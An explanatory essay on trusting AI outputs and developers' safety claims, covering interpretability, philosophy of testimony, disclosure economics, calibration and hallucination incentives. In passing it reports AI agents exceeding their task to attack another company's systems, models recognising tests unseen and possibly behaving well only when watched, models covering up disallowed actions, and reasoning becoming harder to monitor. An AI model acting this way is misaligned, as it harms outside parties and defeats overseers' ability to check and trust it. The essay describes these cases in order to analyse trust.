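# Trusting AI outputs and developers' safety claims when the builders are uncertain

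## What has to be taken on trust, and why the builders are uncertain

People have to decide how far to believe what an AI system produces and, separately, how far to believe what its developer says about its safety. Both questions arise most often with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models respond to text with text, and increasingly carry out whole tasks by operating other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable ones. Most people who use the models, regulate them or are affected by them can check at most a small part of what the models produce and what the developers say.

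An *output* is anything an AI system produces for a user, such as an answer, a proof, a program or a summary. A *safety claim* is a developer's statement that a model, a safeguard or a practice keeps some risk below a stated level. If a small business owner pastes a contract into a chatbot and it replies that a certain clause is valid, a lawyer can settle whether that is true from the statute and the case law, without help from the company that built the model. Developers also argue for conclusions like "this model poses low risk" in documents such as Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Such a conclusion is harder to check because it covers millions of conversations and tasks, most of which have not happened yet, and much of the evidence for it is internal to the company. A month without incidents does little to confirm it, because a model that poses moderate risk would usually have such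 a month too.

A bad contract hurts the business owner, but a false safety claim can hurt people who never used the model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had a coding test to solve and instead attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

*Reliance* means acting on an output or a claim without checking it, and people can rely too much or too little. A business owner over-relies by signing a void clause because a chatbot approved it, and under-relies by rejecting a correct answer and dropping a clause that would have protected the business. Under-reliance attracts less attention because the loss is harder to see.

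### How a model comes to behave as it does

Developers of ordinary software have to take little about it on trust. A food delivery app lets customers leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function, and the programmer can point to the lines. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) uses this example to contrast ordinary software with language models.

The developers of a language model choose a general design, a body of data and a training algorithm. The model begins as billions of numbers with no useful content. The algorithm takes a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the numbers to make similar guesses slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training then rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly. The finished model is a very large file of numbers that contains no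 written rule such as "refuse to help with nerve gas". If the model refuses, it does so because training happened to adjust the numbers in a way that has this effect, without anyone choosing them.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compared training to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the water, the sunlight and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described it similarly to Axios in September 2026. An admission of ignorance deserves some weight when it comes from someone with a product to sell. Amodei also used the essay to call for export controls on chips and more research into the insides of models, from which he said Anthropic hoped to gain commercially, but his description of training does not depend on any of this.

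So developers learn what a model does largely by giving it tasks and watching. People can phrase requests in endless ways, and a developer can try only some of them. Amodei noted that the only way to discover a "jailbreak", a wording that gets past a model's safeguards, is to come across one that works. Deceit is a worse problem for testing, because if a model may behave well only while someone is watching, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence. Amodei likened testing for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is unreliable.

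### How much the study of internals explains

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model instead of watching its behaviour. They initially hoped that each artificial neuron (a small unit of calculation inside the model) would stand for one recognisable thing. Some neurons in image-recognition models did, such as a car detector that responded when other neurons detected wheels in the lower part of the area it covered. But most neurons in language models responded to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

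Anthropic and others partly untangled this with a technique that searches for combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts, which they call features. Amodei reported more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and guessed that even a small model might hold a billion or more. On those figures, the researchers had located about three per cent at best. They had also traced a small number of chains of features by hand, out of what Amodei expected to be millions. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, then one for Texas, then one for Austin. Anthropic said it aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

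In December 2026 that goal looks ambitious. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term programme to fully understand how models work, and toward research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Two of the leading teams are therefore no longer counting on full understanding arriving soon, though their new priorities don't imply that it is impossible.

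The partial methods have still become useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models, one that turns a snapshot of a language model's internal state into a passage of English and another that tries to rebuild the snapshot from the English alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt snapshot matches the original, so the English has to carry information about it. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these readouts indicated that the model was in some cases treating its situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned this. The researchers point out that training doesn't directly reward the English for being faithful to the internal state, so they checked the findings by independent means.

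Researchers disagree about how much these findings explain. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had earlier helped to pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, published a 26,000-word post arguing that researchers had been misreading networks that are in fact fairly orderly. One of his examples was a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cars and cats. It had seemed to respond to unrelated things, but on re-examination it was detecting a V shape common to both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that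 people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure is not comparable with Amodei's, because Amodei was counting named concepts in a single older model. Even if Cammarata is right that the parts are readable, someone still has to read them and work out what they do together.

The older method of reading what a model writes may be becoming less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read one agent's note to itself that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue anyway. Lindsey warned that this kind of access may be disappearing. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

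The same investigation produced so much material that the humans had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", Axios reported. A finding about one model's safety rested partly on the outputs of other models, so anyone who accepted the finding was also relying on answers that nobody had fully checked.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

Philosophers call it testimony when one person believes something because another has said it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) asked how such a belief can be rational when the believer has none of the evidence. His answer was that person B may rationally accept a statement if B has good grounds for thinking that person A has good grounds for it. On this account, a patient who accepts a diagnosis has evidence that the doctor has made the necessary inquiry, but no evidence about the disease. Hardwig did not count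 even a good doctor's word as evidence about the disease. Readers may naturally object to this, but he said that most of the argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's, so that if A's reasons are bad, B has no others.

Experts also have to take things on trust. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics paper on a class of short-lived particles, which had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent a combined total of perhaps 50 working years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed it, measuring some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own article was produced. None of them could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require, and few theorists could have run the experiment. Hardwig concluded that experts are experts partly because they so often take the layman's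 role within their own field. An executive who signs a safety claim based on the work of many teams is in much the same position as one of those authors.

Hardwig also saw that if B believes C, who believes A, someone at the end of the chain must hold the evidence. In the physics case the team did, because it had measured what the paper was about. With a safety claim, a member of the public may believe a journalist, who believes the company, which believes its testers. The testers have seen how the model behaved on the tests they chose and have partial readings of its internals, but the claim is about how the model will behave everywhere else. Even if everyone in the chain is honest and competent, the testers have less evidence than the claim requires.

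Hardwig argued that a rational layman usually defers to experts, since thinking everything through alone would only produce cruder beliefs. But a layman may reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or will not admit a mistake. These suspicions carry more weight from a layman than from a fellow expert, who can find the bias by testing the argument directly. Hardwig also thought that when experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief if possible. Both concerns apply to AI, because a developer judging its own product plainly has an interest in the outcome, and experts disagree about how well anyone understands these models.

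### Trusting a company, relying on a model

Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Trusting someone means depending on their good will, while merely relying on them may mean depending only on their habits, fears or interests. Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he owed them nothing. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, and may also trust the shopkeeper to want the customers unharmed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's phrase for broken trust was "betrayed, or at least let down", which allows for failures less serious than betrayal, though later philosophers often took her to mean that broken trust is always betrayal.

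With a model, "reliance" is a better word than "trust". The owner who accepts the chatbot's reading of the contract is relying on a pattern that has held so far, as Kant's neighbours did when they set their clocks by his walks. The user's grounds for expecting a sound answer are the model's record on similar questions. Developers train models to behave helpfully, and some people may want to call the result good will, but the builders cannot yet look inside a model and confirm a motive.

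A company consists of people who can make promises and break them, so it can be trusted in Baier's full sense. It can also simply be relied on. Someone who believes a safety claim because a lie would bring lawsuits is relying on the company's fear of lawsuits, and loses that reason for belief wherever a lie would carry little penalty or be hard to detect. Baier suggested asking what exactly one person entrusts to another, and how much discretion goes with it. In the American case that Axios described, part of what people entrust to the companies is candour, because the companies, under very light federal regulation, decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour.

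The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that philosophers have not settled whether watching someone closely is compatible with trusting them. If it is not, outside inspection of AI companies replaces trust with reliance. A reader who mainly wants true beliefs about safety loses little as a result.

### Lying, selecting and being mistaken

A developer's good will is not enough to make its claims reliable, because a claim can be false without bad faith. If a developer says "Our model refuses requests for help with biological weapons" and the claim is false, the developer may be lying, reporting evidence selectively, or honestly mistaken.

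Suppose first that the company's own tests showed the model complying one time in five. The announcement is then a lie, and the remedy is to let someone compare the public statement with the internal records, and to penalize discrepancies. Suppose instead that the company ran ten sets of tests and published only the eight that went well. An inspector who checks only the published figures against the records will find nothing wrong. A rule that the company must name its tests in advance and report all of them would help. Or suppose the company published all ten sets and the model refused every time, but all the requests were in English, and the model complies when someone asks in another language. Neither penalties nor full disclosure would catch this, since the company has hidden nothing. Catching it would take a better test, preferably from people who do not share the company's assumptions.

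Because AI developers can see so little of what they build, honest error needs at least as much attention as lying, which public argument about AI companies tends to dwell on. A sincere developer can still be wrong about safety. AI outputs can also fail through error, as when a summary leaves out the one clause that mattered or a confident answer is wrong. Sometimes AI systems do something close to lying. Lindsey lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent misconduct of Claude and other AI systems.

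An honest speaker who is sometimes wrong can still be very useful if their stated confidence is accurate. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Judging calibration takes many statements whose outcomes later become known. A chatbot answering questions about contracts can supply these within an afternoon. But a developer makes only a few safety claims about each model, many of them about events that should be very rare, and may replace the model before anyone learns whether the stated confidence was right.

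## How much a developer's statement should change a reader's mind

Even without a track record, a reader can learn from a single announcement by asking how likely the developer would have been to make it if the model were unsafe. The reader can then use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, to update their belief about the model's safety.

### One announcement, two developers

Say a reader thinks a new model has a 90% chance of being safe. This is the reader's *prior*, the probability they assign before counting new evidence. The developer then announces that the model is safe. Suppose the developer would have a 98% chance of announcing this if the model were safe, and a 60% chance if it were not, because the developer misses some problems and hides others.

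The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a statement is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.98 / 0.60, or about 1.63. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1.63 gives 14.7 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Counting gives the same result. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe, and the developer announces that 882 of these are safe. It also announces that 60 of the 100 unsafe models are safe, so 882 of its 942 announcements, or about 94%, are true.

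A different developer might hide nothing but have tests so poor that it says "safe" in 90% of unsafe cases. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and the developer's statement would raise a reader's belief that the system is safe only from 90% to about 91%.

About 91% of the honest developer's announcements would still be true, and if it stated 91% confidence in each, it would be very well calibrated. But its record would be this good almost entirely because most models in the example are safe, which the reader already knew.

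How often the developer calls unsafe models safe matters most. If it does so for 60% of them, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, even if it also calls every safe model safe. To move the reader from 90% to 99%, it would have to call no more than about 9% of unsafe models safe. With the same ratios, a more sceptical reader who starts at 50% should move to 62% in the original case and only to 52% if the developer is honest but poorly informed. These probabilities are invented, and measuring them for a real developer would take many models whose safety later became known.

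### When talk is free

A developer usually profits from being believed, so it may be tempted to call its system safe whether or not it is. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of temptation using a model of cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot check. A sender who knows more reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They showed that when the two have different interests, the sender reveals only which broad range the truth falls in. The reports can be more informative when their interests are closer.

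Suppose, for example, that a model's safety has a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely beforehand, and that only the developer knows the score. A regulator decides how freely the developer may deploy the model, also on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants the freedom to match the score. The developer always wants 10 points more freedom than that. The regulator can't take exact scores at face value, because a developer with a score of 50 would then report 60.

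A vocabulary of two words can work, though. Suppose "poor" means a score below 30 and "good" means a score above it, and the regulator responds with the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A developer with a score of 20 wants 30 points of freedom, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the developer truthfully says "poor". With a score of 40, it wants 50 and truthfully says "good". But if the developer wanted at least 25 points more than its score, no vocabulary would work, and the regulator should ignore what it said.

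A company determined to release its model regardless of the test results would be in that last position. But a false safety statement usually carries some risk, because it can bring legal penalties or prompt an employee to leak the truth. Developers can also publish evidence that others can check.

### When silence gives bad news away

Economists distinguish checkable evidence from cheap talk. Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that in theories of "verifiable disclosure", speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

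Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box but can choose not to disclose it. If the seller says nothing about a box, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

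Kevin Smith of Stanford, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives an example in which students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so those between 2.9 and 3.8 gain by revealing theirs too. The average of those still silent then drops to 2.45, and more students reveal their grades, until only those with the very worst grades stay silent. Economists call this process unravelling. Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and used the term "extreme skepticism" for the buyer's assumption that a seller withholds information only when it is very unfavourable.

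Real audiences may be less suspicious. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of this game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted fairly accurately how receivers would act, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

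Publishing can also have drawbacks. If revealing a grade hurt Smith's students as much as losing 0.2 grade points, those below 2.4 would stay silent. AI companies have a similar reason to stay silent about risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) points out that results about a model's abilities help sell it, while results about its risks could expose the company to lawsuits. Only four of the 13 companies in the index tested for risks before release and reported the results on release.

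The most accomplished people sometimes don't announce good news about themselves. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that when mediocre people can also obtain a piece of good news, they have the most to gain from announcing it, so announcing it can look bad. They tested this by looking at when university teachers call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines. A highly regarded AI developer might likewise not advertise that its model passed an easy test.

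### When nobody can tell whether the developer knows

In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom acknowledged that buyers in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. One of his answers, in Smith's account, was that some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

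Suppose that one in five of Smith's students have not yet received their grades. Employers can no longer assume the worst about a silent student. The students who do know their grades reveal them only above some threshold T, where

T = [pμ + (1 − p)F(T)m(T)] / [p + (1 − p)F(T)]

Here p is the share of students who don't know their grades, μ is the average for the whole class, F(T) is the share of grades below T, and m(T) is the average of those low grades. The right-hand side is the average grade of everyone who stays silent, so a student exactly at T does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. With p at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.62. Students who know they have a 2.1 say nothing, and employers credit them with 2.62. If half the class had no grades yet, employers would credit them with 2.83, because students with low grades benefit more from silence when more of their classmates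 don't know their grades.

A developer's silence is also evidence about the model that the reader thought 90% likely to be safe. Suppose half of all developers run a perfect test, publish good results and withhold bad ones, while the other half don't test. Of 1,000 such models, 550 then come without results, and 450 of those are safe. Silence should lower the reader's belief from 90% to about 82%. If the reader knew that every developer had run the test, silence should lower it to zero.

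In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released its model Grok 4 without a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* concluded that outsiders could not tell whether any testing had taken place.

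Hendrycks meant to reassure people, but by Dye's reasoning a reader who believed him had grounds to think somewhat worse of Grok 4. This is because a company that has tested its model but publishes no results may be withholding bad ones, while a company that hasn't tested has none to publish. xAI may also have had innocent reasons for not publishing, such as wanting to finish the document first. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the methods and results of its tests for several risks, which gives readers more evidence than an assurance that tests took place.

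Silence about a model's safety is also weak evidence that it is unsafe when developers are silent about almost all models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them and no safety disclosure for 813, or 95%, though the companies could have tested privately. Suppose 90% of these models were safe and every unsafe one was among the 95% with no disclosure. Learning that a model had no disclosure would still lower the probability that it was safe only from 90% to 89.5%.

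When investors learn something bad on their own, managers who had withheld moderately bad news may release it to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. Jung and Kwon (1988) reached this result in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, which extended Dye's theory. If a developer publishes old test results just after an incident, readers learn that it had them while it was silent.

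Dye's uninformed managers know that they are uninformed. An AI developer with poor tests may not know that it is uninformed, and may sincerely announce that its model is safe. Readers would learn little from either its announcement or its silence.

A developer can also influence how much it finds out. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) examines a speaker who privately decides what to investigate before saying anything. A developer could likewise choose a test its model was likely to pass and then report the result honestly. Readers therefore need to know what the developer looked for as well as what it found.

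How much a developer's silence should count against it depends on how likely it is to know the answer. Smith doubts that Dye's theory fits companies' earnings forecasts, because a company must know something useful about its own earnings. Similarly, a large AI developer almost certainly knows how its model handles common requests, so silence about those should count against it. But it may not know how the model would behave in rare situations.

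### Admissions against interest

A statement usually deserves more weight if the speaker had reasons not to make it. Suppose the developer in the original example says "unsafe" whenever it does not say "safe". It would say "unsafe" about 18 of the 900 safe models and 40 of the 100 unsafe ones. Hearing "unsafe" should cut the reader's belief that the model is safe from 90% to 31%, whereas hearing "safe" raised it by only about four points.

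But a developer's admission that its model is unsafe is better evidence that the developer is honest than that it knows whether the model is safe. The honest developer with poor tests would say "unsafe" about 18 safe models and only 10 unsafe ones, so after its warning the reader should still think there is a 64% chance that the model is safe.

Speakers can also benefit from sharing bad news. Smith notes that managers forecast bad news more often than disclosure theories can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits over late disclosure. Some people see AI developers' warnings of danger as marketing. If a company admits that its chatbot flatters users, readers might be more inclined to believe its claims about safeguards against biological weapons. But the admission is no evidence about those safeguards if the company would have made it whether or not they worked.

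Readers also shouldn't dismiss a statement just because it suits the speaker. Futurism quoted Marks, an Anthropic researcher, who complained that xAI had not assessed safety before release or documented any findings. Anthropic competes with xAI, but anyone could check whether xAI had published documentation. Marks's claim that xAI had not done the testing was much harder to check, and Hendrycks disputed it.

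### Precise claims and vague ones

Grossman compared a seller who says a box holds ten oranges with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The buyer can count the oranges, but "best" is too vague to check. "The model refused 490 of the 500 requests on this published list" is like the seller's claim. "The model has robust safeguards" is more like the doctor's, and a developer could say it almost as easily about an unsafe model as about a safe one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks for managing serious risks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, which makes it harder to show that a company has broken its own rules.

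Precision helps only if someone can check the claim. The imaginary regulator could believe the word "good" but not an exact score of 60, because the developer would have inflated any exact score the regulator was willing to believe.

A speaker can also mislead by choosing which precise, true statements to make. Milgrom considered a salesman who knows more facts than a buyer has time to hear. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, so the buyer's best defence is to assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one presented. If a developer reports three excellent scores when it could have reported twenty, readers should assume that the other seventeen are no higher than the lowest of the three.

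Incomplete figures can still be useful. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, ran an experiment in which people could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a second score for the quality of its data. Showing people only the accuracy score helped them avoid the poor systems and improved their results, though it helped less when most of the systems were poor. Another group saw both scores, which gave them full and accurate information. They avoided the poor systems but still relied too little on the good ones, which were right 90% of the time. They handed over only about 58% of the decisions and so earned around 20% less than they could have.

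### Repeated reports

China Economic Review took its figure of 3.6% from Reuters, which took it from SemiAnalysis. Someone who sees the figure in all three places has seen only one count of the models. If SemiAnalysis missed some published results, the figure is wrong in all three.

Readers can become far too confident if they count repeated reports of one claim as independent evidence. Suppose two newspapers repeat the original developer's announcement that its model is safe, and would have printed it whether or not it was true. Their reports add no evidence, so a reader who was 90% confident before the announcement should still be only 94% confident after reading all three. A reader who treats the newspapers as independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 1.63 three times instead of once and reach 97.5%. With ten such reports, the figure would pass 99.9%.

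But a newspaper that checks claims before printing them does add evidence. If it prints every true announcement and drops half of the false ones, its decision to print has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a reader's belief should rise from 94% to about 97%. People who analyse the same data separately, as Hardwig's five groups of physicists did, can also add evidence. They can catch each other's analytical errors, though not a fault in the data.

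The opposite mistake is to count reports as independent because they don't cite each other. Two companies might test their models with the same public list of questions and separately announce that the models refuse dangerous requests. Neither company would find a problem that the list doesn't cover.

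## How often AI answers are wrong, and whether models know it

Researchers have checked many thousands of AI answers against known facts, but error rates vary so much by task, model and grading that no single figure describes how reliable AI is. Users also need to know which answers are wrong, and models can only partly identify those.

### Error rates on different tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Few people could attempt the mathematics, while most office workers use a computer all day, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how often a model will get it wrong.

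The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have published detailed figures on how AI assistants answer questions about news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity common news questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, DW reported.

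The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers about news. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing false claims to broadcasters that had not made them. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 20% of answers had major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information. This 20% is a better measure than the 45% of how often the assistants got the news itself wrong. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%.

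The assistants had been improving. According to ASIS International, an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, compared with 37% in the new study. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026, so the latest figures describe the assistants of mid-2025.

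Many tests count only right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as an admission of ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

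Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined. Fable 5.2 does much worse here, at about 57%, while Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is only 4%. But a model could get 0% by declining every question, so a low rate means little unless the model also gets many questions right.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview once led Artificial Analysis' ranking with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one with 44. Fable 5.2 then scored 67 on a revised version, even though removing the questions that had become too easy lowered most models' scores.

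Even a developer's figure for a single model can change within hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that the hallucination rate listed for GPT-6 Astra fell from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The rate for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time, so the measurement probably changed, not the models.

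### Measuring calibration

A model that is wrong 12% of the time would be much more useful if it expressed doubt about the answers it gets wrong. To test whether it does, researchers ask the model for a confidence figure with each answer and draw a *calibration curve*. They group the answers by stated confidence and plot the share of correct answers in each group against that confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence.

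*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the curve as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The *Brier score* is calculated from individual answers. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

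Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. All ten fall into one group, so the ECE is the gap between 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, or 0.20. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing the total, 2.50, by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Changing only the stated confidence shows how the measures differ:

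| Confidence stated for the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven right, 10% for the three wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), but its scores don't help the user find the three wrong answers. The scores in the last row have a worse ECE but are far more useful. A developer that reports only a low ECE therefore hasn't shown that its model's confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

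ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 four-option questions to 15 models. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367. Larger models within a family were generally better calibrated. A single volunteer says little about people in general, and developers have since released stronger models, but the range shows that a "90%" from one model can mean something quite different from a "90%" from another.

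### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offered an explanation for hallucinations, or confident falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They compared producing a true statement with an apparently easier job, which is sorting a mixture of half true and half false statements using the model's own probabilities. They proved that

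error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny, and the first stage of training tends to keep δ small. If the model has never seen the birthday, it can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, so its sorting error is about one half and almost every date it produces will be wrong. In a related result, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

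These results apply to a model that has completed only the first stage of training. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", so hallucinations are not inevitable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, stresses this point. Kalai and colleagues blamed the persistence of hallucinations largely on how developers grade models. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

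*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

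Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

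The algebra shows that ordinary grading favours guessing, but it cannot show how much of models' actual guessing comes from developers pursuing high scores.

### Trying the remedy

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% of the questions to 9%, but cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer interested only in accuracy would leave the safeguard out. When the questions included the penalty for errors, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

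The models abstained more as the penalty for an error rose, but stating the penalty did not make them cautious enough by itself. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

Small models may barely respond to the stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. They still barely used the threshold when Moon showed them one of their own answers and told them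 how likely it was to be right. A model that often says "I don't know" may therefore be reacting to the wording of the prompt without weighing its chances of being right.

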